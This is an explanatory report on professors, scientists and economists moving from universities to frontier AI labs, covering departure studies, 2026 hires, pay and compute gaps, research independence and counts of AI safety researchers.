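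The researchers who left were also increasingly prominent. At universities that lost at least one AI professor, those who left accounted for about 5% of AI professors' citations between 2005 and 2011 and almost 19% in 2018.

Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 graduates who had founded AI start-ups. When more tenured professors had left a university four to six years before a class graduated, that class produced fewer AI founders, and their start-ups raised less early funding. A typical difference in departures between universities (one standard deviation) was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders and 20% less funding, or about $1.66 million less per start-up.

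That difference in departures is small, equivalent to a university losing 1.2% of its AI professors each year for three years. The average university in the sample had seven AI professors, so losing one in three years would be about four times as large. The effect on the number of founders is also small. The average university produced about two AI founders every three years, and 5% of that is about one founder every 30 years.

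Gofman and Jin think the students missed out on advanced knowledge. Departures had the most effect when the professors worked on deep learning or came from top-ranked departments, and they affected master's and PhD students more than undergraduates. Timing also supports this explanation. Departures one to three years before graduation, when the professors had often already taught the students, had no significant effect on the number of founders.

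They also tested several other explanations. A local recession or a university's general decline should have reduced the number of other software start-ups too, but that number did not change. Most founders set up in a different city from their university, which makes local conditions an unlikely cause. If the best students had started going elsewhere, the universities should have attracted fewer winners of prestigious PhD fellowships, but they did not.

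Professors may be quicker to leave a department whose AI research is already falling behind, and this possibility is harder to exclude. Students there would learn less about AI even if no professors left, which would reduce the number of AI start-ups without affecting other software companies. The LinkedIn search was also incomplete, finding an average of 71% of professors in a check of four universities.

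### Where the leavers went

Few of these moves can have been to today's frontier labs. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, 59% of the under-40s who left universities for industry in 2021 joined companies that were at least 20 years old and had 1,000 or more employees. Just before 2017, the share was half. Google was founded in 1998 and turned 20 in 2018, so some of the apparent shift may be due to Google moving into this category.

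The large established companies include many that have never built a leading AI model. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the professors in Gofman and Jin's sample, Amazon hired 16 and Microsoft 12, but Morgan Stanley, JP Morgan and American Express also hired some. In the payroll data, researchers over 45 often went into health care. OpenAI, founded in 2015, would count among the smaller or younger employers, along with thousands of ordinary start-ups. The six companies in Miserocchi and colleagues' study do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

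The payroll data also end in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Miserocchi and colleagues have career histories up to 2023, but their ICLR comparison covers only people who first submitted in 2020 or earlier. Pay at the labs has since risen far above the levels in these studies. Anthropic's third-quarter pay bill, annualized, comes to about $1.3 million per employee. Fewer than one in ten AI researchers in industry earned that much in 2021, after adjusting for inflation.

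## Professors and scientists hired by frontier labs in 2026

Most of the evidence on the latest moves comes from journalists who count them one by one. The Atlantic found that at least 22 professors from leading American universities moved in 2026, and that more than 80 current or former professors were working at four companies.

The two figures measure different things and overlap. The 80 can include people who left a university years ago and people who still hold a university post. Both figures are minimums because journalists can count only public moves. The smaller figure also depends on which universities count as leading.

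American computer science departments that train PhD students have roughly 7,000 faculty members. If all 22 people were computer scientists, they would be about 0.3% of that total, but labs also hire economists, physicists and lawyers. It is also not clear that 2026 is a record. Gofman and Jin, in their study of student founders, found 40 AI professors who left North American universities for companies or start-ups in 2018 alone. Their search covered banks and every kind of start-up, so the frontier labs may still be hiring more professors than ever. The payroll data from Akcigit and colleagues imply that about 400 AI researchers left American universities for industry in 2021, but most were probably students and postdocs.

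The loss looks larger as a share of professors who work on AI. If the 22 all came from ten departments with 60 professors each, the labs have hired 3.7% of those departments' professors in less than a year, and if a quarter of the professors work on AI, the labs have hired nearly 15% of the departments' AI professors.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, says departures have risen sharply in 2026 and that the consequences are far more serious than most people realize. His remarks appear in 张's article *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which also lists several of the moves. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic the same month. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave in March.

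### A computer scientist and a mathematician

Jelani Nelson has joined Anthropic while on leave from Berkeley. He is known for algorithms that summarize huge streams of data using very little memory, and a company that spends most of its money on compute has good reason to want someone who thinks about efficiency. Berkeley has lost a teacher for now, but Nelson keeps his professorship and may return.

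Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026. The medal is the best-known prize in mathematics and goes to people under 40. He announced at the winners' press conference that he was taking a job in OpenAI's safety division, according to *AI poaching*, a Washington Post article reprinted by Jewish World Review. A count of American professors leaves him out because Toronto is in Canada.

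He may prove fewer theorems after the move, but research on making AI systems behave as intended has gained one of the strongest mathematicians of his generation. The public will benefit if that work makes AI safer, though OpenAI will decide how much of it to publish.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

The scientists who built AlphaFold already worked for a frontier lab, Google DeepMind. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists used to need months or years of experiments to work out some of these shapes. John Jumper, who led the work, and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

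In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team. The Decoder summarized the main findings in *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of its full-time authors had left the company. Those who stayed now work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics and projects built around Gemini, Google's large language model. Others went to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

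Jumper announced in June that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. Noam Shazeer, a leader of Gemini, had announced the day before that he was moving to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, are joining him.

A move from one frontier lab to another does not change the total number of people working at them. Competition between the labs had already drawn Jumper and Adler away from protein research before they resigned from DeepMind. Earlier in 2026, both had joined "Code Strike", a group inside Google that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. They could return to biology at Anthropic, which launched a product for biology and drug discovery this year.

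Google says its science work has widened. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the AI for Science team at DeepMind, told the Financial Times that for nine years the lab had organized projects around grand challenges, each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-powered systems to help scientists in many fields and eventually to automate parts of their work. *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the company attributes the moves to changes in its scientific priorities.

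The new assignments partly support this answer, since fusion and genomics are clearly science. The Gemini projects are harder to classify, because a better Gemini helps biologists and also helps Google sell software. How far the work has widened depends on how many people went to each project.

Scientists outside DeepMind are not very worried about the break-up of its AlphaFold team. A DeepMind spokesperson told *Scientific American* ("DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed") that many of the moves happened more than a year ago. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server are still running. DeepMind also let academics use the trained model behind AlphaFold3, the latest version, and independent groups have built their own versions. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, doubts that the break-up will do serious harm, because other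 people are now doing the work. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School says she would have done the same as DeepMind.

That reassurance applies to the problem the team had largely solved. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. Nobody knows how much progress the team would have made on those questions had it stayed together. Commercial pressure may also make another AlphaFold less likely, since Hassabis's decision to give it away reportedly caused friction inside Google, which had gained prestige from it but little revenue.

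### Pay, shares and the chance to see unreleased models

The largest pay offers have gone to very few people. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a package of $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered to one researcher. That is $62.5 million a year, more than 100 times the inflation-adjusted threshold for the best-paid 1% of university AI researchers in 2021. The researcher had co-founded a start-up and was not a professor, so offers like this are little evidence of what an ordinary professor could get.

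Some well-paid researchers also leave. Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay* discusses Andrew Tulloch, a star researcher whose exit from Meta led to speculation that he would start his own company or join Anthropic. Anthropic has less money than Meta, so if he did go there, pay was probably not the deciding factor.

Shares matter more in 2026 than in most years because the largest private labs are preparing to list on the stock market. If a lab worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was after its May funding round, offers a professor $4 million of shares spread over four years and its value later doubles, those shares will be worth $8 million. A colleague who gets the same $4 million offer after the doubling will receive half as many shares. The early mover also loses more if the price falls. Anyone who expects the price to rise has a reason to move before the listing,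 so some of the professors who left in 2026 might otherwise have left in 2027 or 2028, in which case the present rate of departures will not last.

Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's Graduate School of Business, said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies, citing compute, data and possible stock market listings (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026). Anthropic seems to worry about hiring people for whom money is the motive. According to Axios (2026), its job interviews include a question about putting the company's mission ahead of the future share price, and a source said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

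The work itself attracts some scientists. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, acknowledges the appeal of the wealth that stock listings could create, but thinks Jumper joined Anthropic more for the science than the money. A lab's staff can study models months before anyone outside sees them, and can look inside them in ways that paying customers cannot. Joining a lab may be the only way for a professor to learn how the most capable systems work.

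### How far universities are behind in compute

Gonzalez says equipment is the main reason his colleagues will find it hard to come back. Companies' share of the performance of the world's largest AI computers rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. For an individual professor, money is a better measure of the gap than a share of the world total.

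The American government has responded with the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers outside large companies. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, which combined time on government machines with computing that companies donated.

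The table shows how many AI chips each of three budgets could rent around the clock for a year, at an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour. Anthropic's budget is four times the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

| Budget | Dollars a year | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large research grant, all spent on compute | 1 million | 38 |
| NAIRR, as the task force proposed it | 433 million | 16,500 |
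| Anthropic | 40 billion | 1.5 million |

The full proposal would have given all the academics in the country about 1% of what one lab buys. Anthropic spends as much as the resource's entire six-year budget in about 24 days. Shared equally among 1,000 projects, the budget would buy 16 or 17 chips each, or fewer after paying for staff and other costs. That is enough for much useful research, including experiments on small models and tests of models that companies have released, but nowhere near enough to train a frontier model.

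Universities may well have more computing power than they did five years ago, but labs can still become more attractive because researchers compare their current job offers with each other. The labs' demand also makes academic computing more expensive. When chip rental prices rise by 30%, as Epoch AI reported in May 2026, a grant fixed in dollars buys 23% less computing time.

In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, Schneier and Sanders recommend pooling public resources, as Switzerland has done, rather than having universities try to match the labs' salaries. Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a large language model that anyone can use for free. Projects like this give academics a reason other than pay to stay. They are better suited to researchers who want to build open models than to those who want to study the most capable models, which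 only the labs have.

### What happens while a professor is on leave

A leave of absence often lasts a year or two, and the university normally stops paying the professor's salary. The department can spend that money on a temporary lecturer, so undergraduates still get their courses, except perhaps an advanced one that only the absent professor could teach. It can't hire a permanent replacement while the professor still holds the post, so if the professor resigns at the end of the leave, the search for a successor starts a year or two late.

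Doctoral students have more to lose, because an American PhD usually takes five or six years and a two-year leave covers at least a third of it. Some professors keep supervising in the evenings or by video call, and some of their students get an internship at the lab. Other students have to find a new supervisor who knows less about their topic. A temporary lecturer on a one-year contract can't fill that role, because a student needs a supervisor who will stay until the PhD is finished. In July it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching after he joined Meta or take full leave.

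Before ChatGPT, many company labs let established professors keep part-time university posts, so they could train graduate students while doing company research. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some academics saw no change in how often companies and universities agree on joint posts, but Anasse Bari of New York University said competition for talent had made them rarer. If Bari is right, a department now loses more when a company hires one of its professors than it did ten years ago.

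The labs also affect which students get a doctoral place. The Information reports that Naomi Saphra, who was about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, was getting many emails from applicants and planned to consider how likely each one was to finish the doctorate, as well as how good they were. That is reasonable for a new professor whose own career depends on her students' research. But the applicants most likely to get a company offer are often the best ones, so a supervisor who avoids them turns away strong students before any company has hired them.

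The hiring may also hurt open models, which anyone can download and modify. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and Jain worked on training methods for small open models before he went to DeepMind. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, says the flow of talent to labs with closed models weakens the West's ability to compete with China's open ones. Her argument applies even to professors who never built a model, because developers use the methods that academics publish.

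Departures to frontier labs also disrupt research institutions outside computer science. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had only just become director of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford, left to run Anthropic's policy work and government relations. The chair of the centre's board said the change came "as a surprise to all of us" (Social Science Space, 2026), and the centre had to start looking for a director again.

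### Will they come back?

The case for generous leave is that, if most professors returned, it would serve more as training than as a loss of faculty. A professor who has spent two years at a frontier lab knows which problems matter there and which published methods fail on large models, and can teach this to students who would otherwise never hear it. Such a professor could also advise governments, drawing on knowledge of the labs that few outsiders have.

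Gonzalez sees the appeal of this cycle but expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. He says in 张's article that if he had industry's resources, he would find it very hard to return to research with poorly equipped graduate students.

Past behaviour supports him, since about 70% of earlier leavers stayed in industry over the next five years, although many of them had resigned and had no post to return to. Share awards also give professors a reason to stay. Companies commonly hand over shares in instalments across four years, so a professor who returns after a two-year leave gives up half of them.

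A successful stock market listing could also encourage people who have already received their shares to leave. A professor with several million dollars can ignore the difference between a lab's salary and a university's. Some will go back because they like teaching or want to choose their own problems, and others will start companies. The first large group of leaves of absence from 2026 should end in 2027 and 2028, and universities will then be able to count who returned.

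### New doctorates and new posts

Universities are also gaining people. The *AI Index 2026*, Stanford's annual collection of AI statistics, found that the additional people earning AI doctorates in recent years took academic jobs. This is surprising because companies had hired a rising share of graduates for two decades, and it is strong evidence against the idea that the labs are leaving universities short of junior researchers by hiring new graduates.

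If a field produces 100 doctorates a year and companies hire 70 of the graduates, universities get 30. If the total grows to 120 and companies still hire 70, universities get 50, which is two-thirds more, and companies' share falls from 70% to 58%.

The finding concerns people at the start of their careers, and many academic jobs for new graduates are postdocs that last two or three years. Some will join a company when the contract ends. Miserocchi and colleagues' count, taken three years after the doctorate, is a stricter test. A department that replaces a senior professor with a new graduate also keeps the same headcount but loses experience, and the new hire may need years before they can supervise as many students.

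Canada has recruited 64 researchers, nearly three times as many as The Atlantic counted leaving leading American universities. This is an encouraging sign of what a determined government can do. It is weaker evidence against a drain from academia to the labs, because a researcher who moves to Canada from a university in another country doesn't increase the total number of academics. Recruits who came from companies or turned down a lab to go to Canada would be stronger evidence.

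Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, reports that demand for philosophers who study AI is growing rapidly while other humanities scholars face a dismal job market. These philosophers could supply some of the independent criticism that Schneier and Sanders fear losing, but they can't replace a professor who knows how to train a model or test its security.

Pay and compute do not persuade everyone to join the labs. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) presents the case for staying out and warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. An academic who stays for that reason becomes more valuable to the public as others leave, because fewer people are left to do the same job.

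### Young mathematicians and two reasons to leave

Hiring alone probably can't explain the loss in academic mathematics. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

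Labs could have caused that in two ways. They hire mathematicians, of whom Tsimerman is the most famous, and a student who sees a Fields medallist go to OpenAI may start to see a lab as a normal next step. They also make systems that prove theorems, and a student who has spent three years on a problem that AI might solve next month has reason to doubt a career in mathematics, even without a job offer from a company.

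The second explanation fits the survey better. Labs employ few mathematicians compared with the number in training, so job offers could hardly have changed the plans of 70% of the respondents within a couple of months. News of what AI can prove reaches all of them at once. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the mood may well be worse now.

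The 70% figure measures worry rather than departures. A student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one whose chance fell from 90% to 20%. People anxious about AI may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it. Academic jobs in mathematics were scarce long before AI could prove theorems, and for some respondents AI may have been the last of several reasons to look for work elsewhere.

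Later data on where these people go would help separate the two effects. If they are leaving because the labs are hiring, many should turn up at AI companies, and those with skills the labs want should leave first. If they are leaving because of AI's own results, they should spread out into finance, school teaching and ordinary software jobs, and the branches of mathematics where AI is strongest should lose the most people.

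A university might keep a mathematician who has an offer from Anthropic by providing better pay or more compute. Neither would do much for a student who expects AI to take over the work, and who would need to know what departments will still hire mathematicians to do in five years.

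## Economists hired to study the effects of AI

Frontier labs have also been hiring economists. By the end of July 2026, Google and Anthropic had recruited three professors who study AI's effects on growth and jobs: Charles "Chad" Jones of Stanford, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago.

Governments rely on economists' research on the effects of AI when deciding whether to regulate it or prepare for unemployment. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization that studies AI's effects on workers, says in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) that there is no "endless bench" of experts who know the technology well and have the public's trust.

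### Who they are and how they left

Jones studies what makes economies grow. He has examined how AI could greatly raise growth or cause a catastrophe for humankind, and how "weak links" in work processes could hold growth back. Korinek had been one of ten outside economists advising Anthropic since June 2025 (Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* (2025)). The company announced his hiring in March 2026, when it launched its in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute (Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026)). Jones later joined him there. Imas, who went to Google, holds a chair in behavioural science, economics and applied AI, according to Chicago Booth's *Alex Imas*.

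All three are on leave. The News International reports that Stanford allows tenured professors to take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector.

Jones also co-leads a group advising the US Federal Reserve on productivity and jobs. His co-leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Asha Sharma, who runs Microsoft's Xbox business (SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*). Anthropic says Jones serves as an independent expert, but all three leaders work for companies with a financial interest in AI.

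### What they have published since

In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a model of the American economy up to 2030. In the model, the economy consists of a huge number of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, machines take over more office and professional work. Some of the displaced workers have to find jobs in other occupations, such as nursing or electrical work, and unemployment rises while they look.

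The paper gives three scenarios but no estimate of how likely each one is. The figures below come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, except those in the last row, which are output multiplied by workers' share.

| United States in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
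| Output (trillions of dollars) | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Workers' share of output | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Workers' total income (trillions of dollars) | 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.1 |

Anthropic has published economic scenarios with results that are awkward for a company that sells AI. Workers as a group earn about $20 trillion in every scenario. In the extreme one, AI adds about $11 trillion to output, practically all of it goes to the owners of capital, and nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed.

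The model may still understate the worst case. It leaves out the fall in spending that would follow if many people lost their jobs, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this. But some of the 18 outside economists who commented on a draft saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, an objection Anthropic lists among several it has not yet resolved.

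Imas is more sceptical. In an essay with Ben Moll, one of those 18 reviewers, he dismissed forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. They note that the world would have to grow 16.6% a year to become ten times richer in 15 years, and that the same rate would make it 100 times richer in 30. Moll thinks AI insiders are extrapolating from their own industry to the whole economy.

Both publications are consistent with what the economists' employers say in public. Anthropic's chief executive often warns of upheaval in office work, while Google released a report in July finding that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them. This consistency is weak evidence that the companies pressured the economists, because a company can hire people who already agree with it. Korinek was writing about extreme growth scenarios in 2023, two years before he began advising Anthropic.

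### Four parts of academic independence

Academic independence is easier to judge when it is broken into parts that an outsider can check:

- **Choice of question.** Can researchers study a topic that their employer or funder would rather avoid?
- **Access to data.** Can they see the data they need, and can a critic check their work against the same data?
- **Freedom to publish.** Does anyone else have the right to block, delay or edit a paper?
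- **Pay.** Would their salary, shares or next job depend on what they find?

The scenarios paper does well on publication and fairly well on data, since anyone can put their own assumptions into an online version of the model. It is less clear how well it does on the choice of question, because Anthropic credits its co-founder Jack Clark with providing "direction throughout" and says the model will inform the policies the company proposes. An economist's salary from an AI company does not depend on the result of one paper, but any shares they hold in the company would lose value if research led to costly regulation.

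University professors don't pass every test either, because they usually lack the labs' data and the prospect of a job can influence people who never take one. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has publicly vowed never to work for a big technology company, told Tiku that most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic.

### What a lab offers an economist

A lab offers economists early access to new models and detailed data on what hundreds of millions of people ask its models to do. Anthropic says its institute has information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and promises to report candidly on it.

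Usage data is less helpful for predicting job losses. Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economic research team and left in May 2026, says researchers can't tell from ChatGPT conversations whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. Researchers would learn more by watching a company redesign its work. Payroll records would also help, and academics can already access them, as Akcigit and colleagues did for their study of AI researchers.

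Faster publication is another attraction of working at an AI company, since economics journals can take years to publish a paper. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, who is on leave from Duke University, argues that quick publication helps policymakers while they can still act. But a fast company report reaches the public before independent economists have had time to check it. Major news outlets put the finding in Google's July report straight into their headlines.

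### Why two researchers stayed

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas explained their decision in a September 2026 essay. They argue that AI expertise is power and is gathering in what they call the "Silicon Tower". They cite OpenAI's estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day worked by its median researcher. Because of this concentration of expertise, they warn about losing the ability to govern AI knowledgeably.

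The best argument for joining a lab is that, if the labs hold most of the knowledge, an economist who stays out knows less about the subject. Whether the public gains from the move therefore depends on how much the economist can publish while working there. Kinder is confident that the new recruits will push their employers to release more data, but she says the public will lose out if the recruits can't speak freely.

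Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, says universities also let researchers pursue a question for years without pressure for commercial results. That freedom suits research on how AI changes careers or wages over a decade, which a lab may have little reason to fund.

### What drug trials reveal about sponsorship

The best evidence on whether a sponsor's money affects findings comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would find the same.

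The company-funded studies did at least as well as the others on standard checks of research quality, so careless work doesn't explain the gap. Companies can get better results by testing a drug against a weak competitor or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. They may also fund trials only of drugs that already look promising, which would produce part of the gap without any bias. The first two tactics require control over the research question and publication, and an AI lab can have the same control over its economists' work.

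The percentages themselves don't carry over to AI economics. Medicine has thousands of trials, many testing similar products, whereas the few economists who have studied AI's effect on jobs use very different methods. A drug company also always wants its drug to work, but an AI lab's interests are mixed, since a forecast of rapid automation may excite investors and frighten voters. Even warnings can look self-serving. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favour.

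Economic models may also leave more room for judgement than drug trials do. One key number in the scenarios paper measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, while published estimates range from below one to above one. A low value means that the tasks AI can't do hold back the whole economy, so choosing 0.5 tends to make AI's effects smaller. Earlier research supports that choice, but a sponsor who wanted another result could also find research to justify a different number.

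There is less evidence about funding from technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that, among AI faculty at four leading North American universities whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from big technology companies. The study did not test whether those professors reached different conclusions from their colleagues. The money is also hard to avoid. Casper says he would accept lab funding through a third party because federal support for science has become so uncertain.

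### The dispute at OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economist who had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes a WIRED report in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses. At least one other member of his team had left.

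OpenAI denies suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji in 2024, and that the team examines disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it also has to take responsibility for the outcomes because it puts AI into the world.

Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should fix the problems its researchers find, or that researchers should hold back a finding until the company has an answer to it. The team's place in the company makes the second reading more plausible. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

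Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, complained before Cunningham did. When he left in October 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. His team's economists then moved to Chatterji's group (Fortune, 2024). Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, says former academics have sent him policy papers that their new employers, technology companies he won't name, would not let them publish.

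These accounts make it likely that some labs have held back research, though none of them identifies a blocked paper that outsiders could judge. Mishkin criticizes the choice of research questions, which can leave problems unstudied even if no one blocks a paper. She says AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which every worker is automated, and look less closely at nearer problems such as worsening jobs.

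### Protecting research from its sponsor

Several safeguards could help, and each covers a different part of independence.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed right to publish | A company blocking an unwelcome paper | Questions that nobody studies |
| Plan registered in advance | Changing the test after seeing the data | Forecasts built on assumptions |
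| Disclosure of funding and jobs | Readers mistaking staff for outsiders | Any bias in the work itself |
| Data access for outsiders | A company being the only judge of its data | Data the company won't share |

A right to publish is the most important of these for economists inside a lab. Contracts between American universities and companies commonly let the company delay a paper for a month or two to remove confidential material or apply for a patent, but not suppress it.

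OpenAI offers outside economists weaker protection. In June 2026 it invited proposals for projects using its data, with a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant (OpenAI 2026). Researchers control the design and analysis, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement, share interim findings and publish through a review process agreed with OpenAI. The invitation sets no time limit on the review, which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Privacy is a good reason for a review, but "appropriate context" could cover almost any disagreement about what a result means.

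The programme welcomes uncomfortable questions, including which workers AI displaces and whether it concentrates market power. The first group has 14 projects, with researchers from Columbia, Yale, Berkeley and elsewhere. Three other professors work part-time on OpenAI's own team as "Economists in Residence". Anthropic has offered outside economists grants of $10,000 to $50,000, though it is not currently taking applications. It also publishes data on how people use Claude, which critics can use without its permission, and has promised to publish more detailed data more often.

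Some evidence from medicine suggests that registering study plans reduces bias towards positive results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After that, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes, such as better routine care for patients, may explain some of the drop. The government funded the trials in both periods, which suggests that researchers can favour positive results even without company funding.

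A lab economist could register an analysis plan before looking at usage data. This would help little with a model of 2030, where the results depend on assumptions and there are no data to test yet. It is more useful to let critics change those assumptions, as Anthropic's online version does.

Disclosure takes the least effort of any safeguard and is the easiest to lose track of. When Korinek (2026) gave *Transformative AI*, a keynote talk at the Bank of England, he listed both Virginia and the Anthropic Institute on his slides and stated that the views were his own and drew on research done at Virginia. This disclosure was careful, but a newspaper quoting "a University of Virginia economist" would leave out his Anthropic affiliation.

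The strongest protection may be to have a public body hold the data. Akcigit and colleagues used confidential government records, and the Census Bureau checks results from such records for privacy before researchers publish them. The employers in those records had no say in the conclusions. Labs could deposit usage data on similar terms, although they would still decide what to collect unless a law required more.

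### Professors who oversee a lab

Some professors help supervise a lab while keeping their university job. In October 2026 the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leaders on AI's risks. Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced that he was stepping down as the arts and sciences faculty's senior adviser on AI, where he had helped secure access to Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

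A Harvard salary could make Stubbs a better trustee, because he can oppose Anthropic without risking his livelihood. His physics research doesn't depend on Anthropic's opinion of it either. His conflict of interest is at Harvard, where he remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. If the committee discusses whether to keep paying for Claude, he should leave the room. His successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic, so Harvard may need the same rule for him.

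Other Harvard professors work for labs directly. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has a technical job at OpenAI, and the physicist Michael Brenner does AI research for Google. Both belong to a Harvard programme that encourages professors to keep ties with industry. Unlike professors on full leave, they continue to supervise their students, but the university becomes less independent of the companies.

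Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move to run Anthropic's policy work raises a harder problem for the trust, because he had been one of its trustees since January 2026. If trustees can move straight into senior jobs at the company, they have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee. Many governments make officials wait a year or more before joining a company they regulated, and Anthropic could set a similar rule for its trustees.

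## Safety researchers inside and outside the labs

Safety research is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. Economists can study AI's effects from a university using public data, but safety research is harder to do outside a lab because only employees can use some of the systems that matter most. Safety researchers are also best able to tell when a lab's reassurances are wrong, so it matters how many of them stay outside.

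### A small field and a rough count

An estimated 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. An estimated 500 more did non-technical work such as policy, up from 100.

These figures come from listing organisations known for safety work and adding up their staff. For organisations that also do other work, the count relies on a guess about how many staff work on safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI called the center's entry a major undercount and put the true number at about 18. Academics who study safety in ordinary computer science departments are mostly missing. Revisions have also raised the estimates, with the one for 2016 going from under 50 technical researchers to more than 100.

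The split between labs, non-profits and universities is less certain than the total. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several safety teams at Google DeepMind alone, including one for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and one for automating safety research. It is a matter of judgement whether to count an engineer who maintains a monitoring system. Many people also have ties to more than one institution. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had one author on an Anthropic fellowship, one at Berkeley and one on Anthropic's staff.

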